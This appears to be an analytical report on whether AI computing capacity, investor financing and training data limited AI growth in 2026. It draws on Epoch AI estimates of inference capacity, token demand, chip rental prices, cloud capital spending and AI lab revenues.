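The first term is the time for arithmetic and the second is the time for moving data. Most of the 869 milliseconds goes to loading 500 gigabytes of parameters a thousand times. This loading takes the same time whether the rack serves one user or hundreds, so output per second rises with the number of users until arithmetic becomes the limit at about 870 users.

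Epoch AI also assumed that a small helper model drafts several tokens at a time for the large model to check. In theory, a GB200 rack could then produce about 610,000 output tokens a second. Real hardware falls short of its advertised speed, so Epoch AI fitted the calculation to 111 test runs and lowered the figure to 400,000. Across 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 racks of the faster GB300, the total is about 20 billion tokens a second.

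Prompt length alone changes this total 40-fold. The total falls to 6 billion with prompts of 25,000 tokens, which are typical of coding agents, and to 0.5 billion with prompts of 128,000 tokens.

The low end may be too pessimistic. Epoch AI treated every request as new, but an agent resends mostly the same text at each step, and the server can reuse its earlier work on that text. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a set of agent sessions in which servers could do this for more than 95% of the text. It also reports that agent sessions now dominate the traffic of commercial AI services, so the amount of reuse matters a great deal.

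### How many tokens people want

Epoch AI compared capacity with two rough measures of demand. The first is actual use. Google was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second, and the newsletter Exponential View put the total for all providers at about 5 billion. Both figures had grown around tenfold in a year. They probably include prompts as well as answers, so they must be converted to output tokens to be compared with capacity. The table converts the worldwide total, assuming in each row that all requests have the same length.

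| Prompt and answer (tokens) | Output capacity per second | Output in use per second | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 560 million | 3% |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 190 million | 3% |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 39 million | 8% |

On these figures, Blackwell chips alone could have served all of the world's AI use at least twelve times over. But in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, the AI policy expert Lennart Heim mentions reports that about 60% of AI companies' compute goes to research and development rather than to serving customers. Many customers also use models that cost more to run than Kimi. Epoch AI's guesses about profit margins imply that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 costs almost four times as much to run.

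If 40% of the chips serve customers, average use is half of the daily peak, and the typical model costs 3.75 times as much to run as Kimi, usable capacity falls by about 95%. It would then be roughly twice actual use for short prompts and about a third below it for the longest ones. Older chips would add some capacity. Plausible assumptions can therefore produce either a surplus or a shortage, so the estimate can't show which one existed in May.

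The second measure extrapolates from heavy users. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about a million output tokens per person per day. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day, enough for about 25 million output tokens from Kimi. There are about 30 million software engineers worldwide, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI daily. If the same share of all engineers used as many tokens as Meta's average or Apple's limit, they would need between 0.2 billion and 4 billion output tokens a second.

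The upper figure is a poor guide to what customers would pay for. If 14 million engineers each spent $300 a day for 250 working days, their employers would pay more than $1 trillion a year. By comparison, Anthropic's annualised revenue was reportedly approaching $45 billion in May, after growing faster than that of any other company its size, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

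Growth rates are the stronger part of Epoch AI's argument. Epoch AI projected that capacity would grow 3.4-fold a year while demand grew about tenfold. At those rates, demand would use up a twofold surplus in about eight months. But the tenfold figure measures usage, which grew partly because better models became available at lower prices. Epoch AI acknowledges that it could not hold price and model size constant.

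Some published token counts are also wrong. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges 'Bubble' Narrative* (2026) reports that demand rose from about 6 million tokens a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion in March 2026, a 2,500-fold increase in five months. The first number should be 6 billion, which OpenAI announced for its developer service that October. Even the marketplace OpenRouter, a much smaller business, served over 100 trillion tokens in 2025, or about 200 million a minute, according to Demirer and colleagues. With the correct figure, use rose 2.5-fold, equivalent to ninefold growth a year, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate.

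### Why the growth rates for capacity differ

Epoch AI has since published several other growth rates for computing capacity. They measure different things.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI computing capacity | 3.3× | since 2022 | Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* |
| Capacity sold each quarter | 2.5× | since 2024 | Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* |
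| Computing capacity in 8-bit arithmetic | 2.6× | one year | Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* |
| Capacity to run agents | 4.6× | one year | Li |

The first two rates differ partly because one covers all existing chips and the other only new sales. Sales grew about sixfold in 2023, and that surge still raises the total's average growth rate. If sales start at 1 unit, grow sixfold the next year and then grow 2.5-fold a year, the total goes from 1 to 7, 22, 60 and 153 units, so its annual growth falls from sevenfold to 3.1-fold, 2.7-fold and 2.6-fold. Unless sales growth speeds up again, total capacity will soon grow only about 2.5-fold a year.

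Sales may already be slowing further, but Epoch AI found the evidence was not statistically significant. Buyers may also have been between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet recorded sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July. Other suppliers were expanding quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the total computing power of the Google AI chips that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters.

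Capacity to run agents grew faster than arithmetic capacity because agents also depend on memory and on the connections between chips. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li built an index that includes both, and newer chips improved more on it than in raw arithmetic speed. The 4.6-fold growth covers a single year in which buyers moved to Blackwell, so it may not continue. If it did, tenfold growth in demand would use up a twofold surplus in about eleven months instead of eight.

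### Rental prices for chips

Prices are clearer evidence than token estimates of whether demand or supply limits compute. In the spring of 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that one-year rental prices for the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022, had risen 40%. Epoch AI put that year's increase in chip rental prices at about 30%, and the research firm Omdia put it at 48%. The three figures cover different contracts and periods, but all are large increases for equipment that normally loses value.

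Rents for the newest chips rose even more. The investor Tunguz cites an index in which the rent for Nvidia's B200 rose from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 six weeks later. Its premium over the previous generation grew from $0.28 to $1.80. Tunguz also found that every major model release since September 2025 came just before or during a jump in the price. That would fit a surge in demand, but developers now release models so often that many jumps would follow a release by chance.

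Records of advertised prices cover a longer period. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks the median price in each of three groups of chips. The last column shows what the price would have been if it had fallen by a third each year, which is about how fast the cost of computing on new chips has fallen.

| Chips released | October 2024 | November 2026 | On the normal trend |
|---|---|---|---|
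| 2024 and later | $2.12 | $5.45 | $0.92 |
| 2020–2023 | $1.35 | $1.60 | $0.59 |
| Before 2020 | $1.77 | $1.06 | $0.77 |

The price of chips from 2020–2023 was 2.7 times the trend. The oldest group became cheaper, but its price was still almost 40% above the trend. The increase for the newest group is less reliable because expensive models such as the B300 were not yet on sale in October 2024. The mix of chips and sellers also changed in the other groups, though probably not by enough to explain prices this far above the trend.

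Advertised prices can be well above what customers pay. In mid-October 2026, the median advertised price to rent an H100 was $3.53 an hour, while an index of actual transactions was $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). But even $2.74 is a high price for a four-year-old design.

Prices were still high at the end of November. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $9.52 an hour for the B200 and $10.85 for the B300, and H100 and H200 prices also rose that week. These are implied prices, so comparing them with the $4.95 from April could exaggerate the increase.

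Memory prices followed a similar path at first. SemiAnalysis reported in the spring that AI demand had driven up the prices of both working memory (DRAM) and storage (NAND). Heim expected higher memory prices to make smartphones more expensive the next year. By November, some storage prices were rising while others were falling.

Sales of computing capacity stayed close to their 2.5-fold trend, while prices were far above trend. This means that a jump in demand created a supply bottleneck.

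### Usage limits and sold-out capacity

AI companies mostly responded by rationing their products. In late March 2026, some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's Claude used up their five-hour allowance within 20 minutes. Anthropic told subscribers they would reach their limits faster at peak times, and it stopped some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. OpenAI began to close its video generator, Sora, while use of its coding assistant was growing rapidly. Omdia's Vlad Galabov said OpenAI wanted the compute for its core services.

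Anthropic tightened its usage limits at peak times and offered incentives to use Claude at other times, which makes sense mainly if its servers were full at the peak. A company with flat-rate plans can save money by limiting heavy users even when it has idle chips, but those users cost it about the same at any hour, so this gives it little reason to set tighter limits at peak times.

Anthropic also agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2. If all the money were for Colossus 1, the price would be about $5.70 an hour for each H100 equivalent. The true price is lower because the deal includes chips in Colossus 2, but Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium. The deal suggests that xAI needed those chips less than Anthropic did, so the shortage did not affect every developer equally.

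Amazon's chief executive said that its cloud business, AWS, had largely sold its 2027 capacity and "a good chunk" of its 2028 capacity, according to DCD's *AWS capacity "largely" sold out in 2027, Amazon CEO claims*. The statement does not cover EC2, the AWS service that rents out servers. It also doesn't include the number of customers who made the bookings, and Anthropic alone has signed up for several gigawatts of capacity from Amazon.

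### How token use responds to price

If a small price increase made customers use far fewer tokens, AI companies could end the shortage without new chips. The best available estimate of how price affects token use comes from Demirer and colleagues, who compared hosts of the same model using 32,539 daily observations and controlled for each host's speed, delay and maximum prompt length.

| What the estimate compares | Elasticity | Standard error |
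|---|---|---|
| All models and hosts on the same day | −0.55 | 0.09 |
| Hosts, allowing for differences between models | −1.08 | 0.19 |
| Price changes by a host, relative to others with the same model that day | −1.11 | 0.22 |

The first estimate is too close to zero because it doesn't adjust for differences in quality. The third, which Demirer and colleagues prefer, also adjusts for lasting differences between hosts, such as reliability. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.7 to −1.5, so the data can't establish that the elasticity is greater than one in magnitude, even for a single host.

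The short-run figure for the whole market is almost certainly smaller, because traffic moves easily between hosts. OpenRouter can choose the host automatically, partly by price. The estimate is best treated as an upper limit on how much total use would change within days or weeks.

Some evidence suggests that demand responds more to price in the long run. *State of AI* reports that customers of some very cheap, fast models began to send longer prompts and repeat tasks more often, and used more tokens in total. However, these models were also improving and becoming better known, which may explain some of the increase.

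An elasticity near one can't explain most of the growth in use. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, estimate that the price of AI output of a given quality falls by about 70% a year, mainly because new models arrive rather than because developers cut the prices of old ones. With an elasticity of 1.11, that would raise use 3.8-fold. The remaining factor of 2.6 in tenfold growth must come from new customers, new uses or a delayed response to earlier price drops.

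OpenRouter's own weekly volume grew even faster, from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, or about 35-fold a year. Its customers also still seem to want better models. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model loses half its share of revenue within twelve weeks, mostly to newer models from other developers. But these customers can switch models easily, unlike many large companies.

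### Reasons to doubt the demand

Some of the demand may depend on prices that don't cover costs. Heim points out that a $20 subscription often pays for less compute than the subscriber uses. If companies had to double such prices, and the price elasticity of demand were between 0.5 and 1, use would fall by 29–50%, which could be enough to end a shortage. Underpricing is probably less of a problem when customers pay per token, since Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI earns a 50% gross margin on those sales.

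Employees may also use tokens that bring their employers little benefit. Meta's 60 trillion tokens would have cost roughly $140 million at Anthropic's list prices, but its staff did not have to weigh that cost against the benefit. The value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use has been doubling about every month, and they don't pay for it either. A company that rewards staff for using AI will see even more use, whether or not the work improves. Managers can withdraw such rewards quickly, so this demand is less secure than a customer's paid subscription.

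Many of the people who describe the shortage benefit from it. Amazon can sign longer contracts if customers fear that capacity will run out, and that fear can also lead them to order more than they need. Galabov argued in April that demand was high "because we’re using it", but Omdia sells research to the technology industry. Index prices and Anthropic's rental deal are stronger evidence than these statements because buyers had to pay.

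A few buyers account for much of the growth in AI compute. OpenAI and Anthropic had about 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples in a year while the world's triples, they will take between 23% and 30% of all the new capacity. Epoch AI considers them the most likely cause of the rise in rental prices. If either company scaled back its plans, pressure on supply could ease even if everyone else still wanted more. Both depend on outside investors to finance their purchases.

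These doubts are consistent with a shortage of compute in 2026. Subsidised customers and wasteful employees still fill servers, and spending on chips raises their price just as much when the money comes from investors as when it comes from customers. But the doubts make it more likely that the shortage could end because demand falls, before suppliers have built enough capacity.

### Signs that demand has turned

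If demand is approaching saturation, spending on tokens should slow before token use does. According to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026), paid token use rose 79% from October to November while the average price fell 39%. Spending rose only 8%, after rising 40% the month before.

This fits an elasticity of about 1.2, but only if the price cut caused all the extra use. Customers may instead have moved to cheaper models, which would lower the average price even if no seller changed its prices. EconoTimes suggests that competition had increased. Monthly growth of 8% is still 2.5-fold growth a year, the same rate as sales of new computing capacity. Chip rental prices were also rising in November, so slower spending growth had not yet affected the compute market.

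If computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and its price falls by a third, spending on compute should grow about 1.7-fold a year, or 4–5% a month. Slower growth in token spending for several months in a row would suggest that customers no longer wanted all the new capacity at normal prices. A single weak month could reflect a promotion or the release of a cheap model.

Rental prices would provide a second check. They normally fall by about 3% a month. If transaction prices fell much faster for both old and new chips, demand would probably have weakened or supply would have caught up. Sales of new capacity could distinguish the two, since they would drop below trend only if demand were weak. A faster fall for old chips alone would be less informative, because Rubin's arrival should make them less attractive anyway.

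Other evidence that demand is the constraint would include AI companies lifting usage limits without adding chips, developers failing to find tenants for their data centres, or customers cancelling AWS bookings for 2028.

The hardest test of demand may come when the chips now on order come into use. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the compute produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's best models. Those agents could easily work more hours than all American knowledge workers do now. *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) estimates that the number could reach nearly 2 billion with cheap models. Software engineers, today's heaviest users, number only about 30 million, so most of the agents would have to be put to paid use in other occupations.

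## How long investors can pay for the growth

A funding limit could end the growth in AI spending before demand saturates or supply runs short. Investors have to pay for a data centre years before it earns anything, so they decide based on the demand they expect. If they start to expect less demand, orders can fall long before customers change what they buy.

Suppose a cloud company always orders enough capacity for the sales it expects in two years. If it expects sales to triple each year, it will need nine times its present capacity, so it orders eight new units for every one it has. If it lowers its forecast to doubling each year, it will need four times its present capacity, so it orders three new units instead of eight. Orders drop by more than 60%, even though customers would still double their use every year. Fibre companies similarly stopped building after 2000, while internet traffic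 kept growing.

Anthropic warned investors about this risk in November 2026. Most of its revenue depends on how much customers use its models, and many customers can cut back at any time, while its compute contracts run for years. The company said it may sign such contracts "based on revenue expectations that may not be realized" (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*).

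### Capital spending by the cloud companies

Capital spending, or capex, pays for buildings, chips and other equipment that lasts for years. Capex at the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, according to Stewart. It reached $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, within 1% of what Epoch AI had projected in February. If the same trend continues, capex would total $770 billion for the whole year and more than $1 trillion in 2027.

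Spending then sped up. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. The table shows how their plans for 2026 changed during the year.

| Company | Plan in October | Change since January | Change since July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | up $20 billion | none |
| Google | $195–205 billion | up $20 billion | none |
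| Microsoft | $170 billion | up by as much as $30 billion (from an estimate) | down $5 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | low end up $20 billion, high end up $10 billion | low end up $5 billion |
| All four | $720–740 billion | up by as much as $100 billion | high end down $5 billion |

The four companies had spent about $515 billion by the end of September. Their October plans therefore leave $205–225 billion for the fourth quarter, about what they spent in the third. That could be the first sign of a plateau, but their January plans turned out to be too low. Microsoft cut its figure because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, not because it was short of money.

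Outside forecasters underestimated the increase too. According to The Next Web (2026), Wall Street's average forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July.

The research firm TrendForce covers nine companies: the four above plus Oracle, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. It expects their capex to rise 106% to $957 billion in 2026 and another 60% to more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. TrendForce had earlier forecast 50% growth for 2027.

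### Higher prices and more equipment

Some of the increase in capex pays for higher prices. Until 2026, capex grew about 70% a year and chip performance per dollar about 49%, so the computing power companies bought should have grown 2.5-fold a year. Estimates from chip sales give the same rate (You). If capex doubled in 2026 and performance per dollar stayed on trend, purchases of computing power should have roughly tripled. If they grew only 2.5-fold, each dollar bought about a sixth less than it would have on trend.

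This comparison is rough because capex covers more than AI chips, and companies often pay for a building long before they fill it. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out that some of the money goes to leases and power contracts for future capacity, and some to maintaining existing systems.

Memory accounts for much of the rise in chip costs. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts memory at 63% of the component costs of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024. If spending on the other components had stayed the same, spending on memory would have risen 57% and total component costs 30%. Higher memory prices explain only part of this increase, because newer chips also contain more memory.

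Anthropic has also paid higher prices for compute. In the third quarter it spent $5 billion on short-term capacity, which cost much more than similar capacity under multi-year contracts, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026) ("Anthropic's third-quarter compute and infrastructure spending reaches $9.9 billion, 58% of revenue"). If the premium was 30%, the same capacity would have cost about $1.2 billion less under multi-year contracts. Anthropic's spending therefore grew faster than its computing capacity.

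### What Anthropic and OpenAI spend and earn

The cloud companies can pay for data centres with money from older businesses such as advertising and online shopping. Anthropic and OpenAI have no such businesses and rent most of their compute. The table combines Epoch AI's estimates with company figures.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in compute spending | about 4× a year | about 3× a year |
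| Compute spending | $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | $50 billion planned for 2026 |
| Revenue | about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | over $40 billion a year in August 2026 |
| Growth in revenue over a year | about 12× | about 3× |

Anthropic's revenue covers its compute bill, but the margin is shrinking. Compute cost 48% of revenue in the second quarter and 58% in the third. OpenAI's position looks weaker. If its revenue grew at a steady threefold a year, it would earn about $37 billion in 2026, well short of the $50 billion it plans to spend on compute. The two companies' revenues aren't fully comparable, because when customers buy through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full price and OpenAI counts only its share.

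Anthropic also reported a net loss of $23.3 billion for the third quarter. If revenue was $17 billion and compute cost $9.9 billion, other expenses must have come to about $30 billion, so Rubio-Licht can't be right to blame the loss mostly on computing costs. Non-cash accounting charges may explain much of the other expenses, since the company also lost $12.1 billion in the same quarter of 2025, when its revenue was only $1.4 billion.

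Anthropic's future commitments are a better measure of the risk. It expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, mostly on infrastructure, including about $448 billion before the end of 2030. That is roughly $105 billion a year, or one and a half times its current annual revenue. If its spending started at about $40 billion a year and continued to quadruple annually, Anthropic would use up the $448 billion by the autumn of 2028.

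Anthropic's revenue growth may already be slowing. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)*, gives quarterly revenue of $4.8 billion, $11.6 billion and $16.8 billion, and estimates that monthly revenue barely rose between July and September. A reported annual rate of $65 billion at the end of July fits this, because revenue for the whole quarter works out to $67 billion a year. But Anthropic was short of compute at the time and paying extra to get more, so any slowdown may reflect a lack of servers rather than a lack of customers, and we can't tell which from revenue alone.

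### Spending more than the business brings in

Operating cash flow is the cash a company's business brings in before it invests any. Epoch AI found that the combined operating cash flow of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle has grown about 23% a year since 2023, while their cash capex has grown about 70% a year. If those trends continued, capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, or between the second and fourth quarters depending on the starting date used for the trend.

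The companies reach this point at very different times. Oracle had already passed it by June, and Amazon was about to. Alphabet would follow in early 2027, Meta later that year and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2028. Amazon's cash flow after capex fell to $1.2 billion in the year to March, from about $26 billion a year earlier, even though its operating cash flow rose 30%. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that the cloud companies' combined capex exceeded their operating cash flow in the second quarter.

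All five companies are still profitable. Accountants spread the cost of a server over its working life, so a company that pays $100 billion for servers expected to last five years reports a cost of $20 billion a year. Financial strain therefore appears in profits much later than in cash.

Companies can cover the difference by borrowing, selling shares or spending savings. Alphabet recently raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports a Bank of England estimate that the large cloud companies will issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. That would be more than double the 2025 amount and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

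The bond market could probably absorb another year or two of this growth. If the five companies' capex and cash flow were both about $800 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, then on current trends the gap between them would reach almost $400 billion a year by late 2027 and $1.1 trillion by late 2028. The Bank's figures imply that companies with good credit ratings issue about $3.8 trillion of bonds a year. To fill the 2028 gap with bonds alone, the five companies would have to issue almost 30% of that amount.

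The gap could widen faster if their older businesses slow. InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026) ("Tech giants will spend $750 billion on AI despite a slowdown in their core business") reports that Amazon's advertising revenue grew 11% in the third quarter, the slowest growth since the company began publishing the figure in 2022. Alphabet lost almost $500 billion of market value after its results, although it hadn't raised its capital spending plan. Investors' patience matters more to a company that needs to raise money by selling shares or bonds.

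### Suppliers that back their customers' debts

Anthropic's borrowing for Google's AI chips shows how a young company can raise so much. A separate company borrows $34.5 billion, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which helps to make the chips, guarantees much of the debt. Epoch AI gives the terms:

| Debt | Amount | Broadcom's guarantee | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
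| First to be repaid, group 1 | $6 billion | Yes | 1 point above US government bonds |
| First to be repaid, group 2 | $24 billion | Yes | 5.75% |
| Last to be repaid | $4.5 billion | No | 8.5% |

Lenders charge 2.75 percentage points more for the debt without a guarantee. Part of that compensates them for being repaid last, so the guarantee is worth less than 2.75 points. Some investors were evidently willing to lend against Anthropic's promises and the chips alone, but they supplied only 13% of the money.

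Epoch AI's view that financing won't soon limit compute depends partly on such guarantees, which may be hard to expand. Broadcom and its partners hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing by 2028, and this first deal covers a little over one. At the same cost per gigawatt, they would need nearly $700 billion, and Broadcom's maximum liability would grow from $29 billion to more than $500 billion. If AI developers stopped paying, Broadcom would owe money on the guarantees just as its chip sales fell.

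Investments can also return to the investor as sales. According to the investment firm InterCapital, Amazon agreed in April 2026 to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, which promised to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. The new investment covers at most a quarter of that, so Anthropic has to find the rest from customers or other investors. Some of Anthropic's commitments are easier to drop. Its contract for SpaceX's Colossus data centres is worth up to $45 billion, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice.

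The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one part of the financial system is now more likely to spread to others. It also describes repeated swings in what investors expect AI companies to earn. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Bank puts the debts, leases, guarantees and purchase commitments of six large companies at just over $4 trillion, which is the total they have promised to pay, not an estimate of losses. Alphabet alone lists $1.08 trillion of commitments, some running past 2031, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026).

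Money may already be the tightest limit for smaller companies. The Information argues that capital has replaced compute as the main bottleneck, in an article introducing a discussion with executives from the cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. These companies have no advertising business to fund them, and rising interest rates hurt them more than larger companies. Epoch AI's view of Anthropic and The Information's view of these companies could therefore both be right.

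### When current growth would become unaffordable

Worldwide AI capex was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, which Epoch AI puts at almost 1% of world output, or the equivalent of 3% of US output. The table projects this spending at growth rates of 70% and 40% a year, starting from 0.9% of world output in mid-2026 and assuming that output grows 5% a year including inflation. The first row compares the five cloud companies' capex with their operating cash flow, assuming that cash flow continues to grow 23% a year.

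| AI capital spending reaches | At 70% growth | At 40% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the cloud companies' cash flow | 2028 | 2031 |
| 5% of US output | 2027 | 2028 |
| 10% of US output | end of 2028 | 2030 |
| 20% of US output | 2030 | 2033 |
| 5% of world output | 2030 | 2032 |
| 10% of world output | 2031 | 2034 |

The United States devotes roughly a fifth of its output to all investment, including houses, roads and factories. At its current growth rate of 70% a year, AI spending would match that in 2030. Much of the money comes from and goes to other countries, so AI spending wouldn't have to displace all other American investment to reach that level. But without much faster economic growth, this rate can hardly last beyond the end of the decade. If the starting figure for AI spending were wrong by a factor of two, these dates would move by only about a year and a half.

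The largest developers would reach such limits sooner because they are growing faster. Anthropic's compute spending would pass $950 billion a year around the end of 2028, as much as TrendForce's nine companies are investing in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI can outgrow the industry for a while by taking a larger share of the world's compute. If they start with 20% and grow a third faster than the total, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, quadrupling their compute each year would require the whole industry's spending to grow about 2.7-fold a year, even with chips improving at their usual rate.

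### Earlier investment booms

AI spending is already high by the standards of most earlier booms. NASA spent $4.5 billion, or about 0.55% of US output, in 1966, at the peak of the Apollo programme. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion over three years, a total equal to nearly 1% of US output in 1945, or about a third of a percent a year on average. American telecommunications investment peaked at a little over 1% of output around 2000.

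Railways show that private investors can go further. Historians usually put British railway investment in 1847 at around 7% of national income. Investment then fell sharply, although traffic kept growing. At its current growth rate, AI spending would reach a similar share of US output in 2028. But railway tracks last for decades, while AI chips lose much of their value within a few years, so AI investors have far less time to get their money back.

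### Carey's 2018 forecast

The researcher Ryan Carey tried to work out how long AI spending could grow in 2018, when OpenAI had found that the compute of the largest experiments was doubling every 3.5 months. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, combined this with a tenfold fall in the price of computing every 4 to 12 years. The cost of the largest experiment would then rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. The time until it reached a spending limit was

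years left = (years per tenfold rise in cost) × log₁₀(spending limit / current cost)

Carey started from a cost of about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system, and set the limit for a private company at $20 billion, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google. The trend could then continue for 3.5 to 4.5 years before reaching that limit. The US government could spend 1% of national output, or $200 billion, which would extend the trend to five or six years. Much cheaper specialised chips could extend it to about ten years.

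The trend ended well before it reached any of these limits. Epoch AI found signs that growth in frontier compute slowed around 2018, from more than tenfold a year to about fourfold. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* estimated that staying on the old trend would have required training a model with about 100 times the compute of OpenAI's GPT-3. That would have cost $0.2–1.5 billion, compared with $5–12 million for GPT-3.

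Carey had called the estimates upper bounds, and they held, but they didn't predict how early the trend would break. Large technology companies could easily have afforded a $1 billion run, yet none paid for one, presumably because they didn't expect it to earn that much.

Carey's $20 billion limit on private spending also no longer looks binding. OpenAI alone plans to spend two and a half times that on compute in 2026, though not on a single training run. The largest runs cost about $500 million. If that cost grew 3.5-fold a year, it would reach $20 billion in about three years and $200 billion in a little under five.

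### Whether revenue can catch up

Optimists reply that AI revenue is growing fast enough to pay for the investment. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) has the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripling in 2024, more than quadrupling in 2025 and then rising from $30 billion to $105 billion by August 2026. Hardly any company with more than $1 billion in revenue has ever grown this fast. You and Bye also expect revenue to keep rising for a while even if models stop improving, because many potential customers have not yet adopted the existing ones.

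The generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year in August. TrendForce's nine companies will spend about $2.5 trillion on capex in 2026 and 2027 combined. If the equipment lasts five years on average, it will cost about $490 billion a year, before electricity, staff and interest.

| Yearly growth in AI revenue | Revenue at the end of 2027 (annual rate) | Compared with $490 billion |
|---|---|---|
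| 3× | $880 billion | 80% more |
| 2× | $510 billion | 4% more |
| 1.5× | $350 billion | 30% less |

AI revenue doesn't have to cover the full amount, because some of the equipment runs search, advertising and ordinary cloud services. Buildings also last much longer than five years. But the calculation leaves out equipment that companies bought before 2026, and customers' payments also have to cover the developers' own research. Tripling would probably justify the investment so far, but 50% growth probably would not.

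You and Bye acknowledge that growth may have slowed during 2026. The two developers' revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter, then took about four months to double again. Doubling every four months is still eightfold growth a year, so growth could slow a great deal and remain above threefold. You and Bye also calculate that revenue growing threefold a year would equal today's world economy in about six years. The optimists therefore need revenue to keep growing very fast for only a few more years, provided that capex growth slows first.

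## Whether training data is running out or needed less

Investors can fund more chips but can't increase the amount of past human writing, so text could limit training even if money does not. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues made a prominent forecast of when developers would use up the public portion of that writing. They revised it in 2024, and enough time has passed to compare both versions with what developers did.

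### The forecast and its revision

The 2022 version made five estimates of the total stock of text, some of them based on Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), the number of internet users and all recorded speech. They ranged from about 100 trillion words to more than 100 quadrillion. Villalobos and colleagues combined them into a central estimate of 740 trillion words, which they expected developers to use up between 2030 and 2050.

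Developers preferred to train on high-quality text, such as books, scientific papers, news and filtered web pages. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that about 9 trillion words of such text existed. They added up digitised books, papers and public code, and assumed that these would make up 30–50% of a large high-quality dataset.

They projected the use of text by extending past growth in datasets and by working backwards from training compute. Under the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of C operations uses

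D = √(20 · C / 6)

tokens. The 2024 version gave the two projections equal weight.

| | 2022 version | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Stock of good text | about 10 trillion tokens | 300 trillion tokens (100 trillion to 1 quadrillion) |
| Year of full use | 2024 (2023–2027) | 2028 (2026–2032) |

Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, which summarises the 2024 version, explains why the estimated stock grew 30-fold. Researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could train a model better than books and papers, which raised the estimate fivefold. They had also found that developers can train a model on the same text several times, which raised it by another factor of two to five. Together these changes bring the estimate to 100–250 trillion tokens, most of the way to the new figure. The ceiling rose because developers learned to use more of the text that already existed, not because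 people had written 30 times as much in two years.

### What developers have used since

The 2022 version's forecast of data use was roughly right, but its estimate of the stock of good text was too low. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, which already exceeded that estimate, and later datasets were larger.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its largest model on 33 trillion tokens. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes four models trained on 22 trillion tokens, of which about 10 trillion are synthetic. Two Korean models were trained on less data, 12.5 trillion tokens according to *Motif 3* (2026) and 8.2 trillion according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026).

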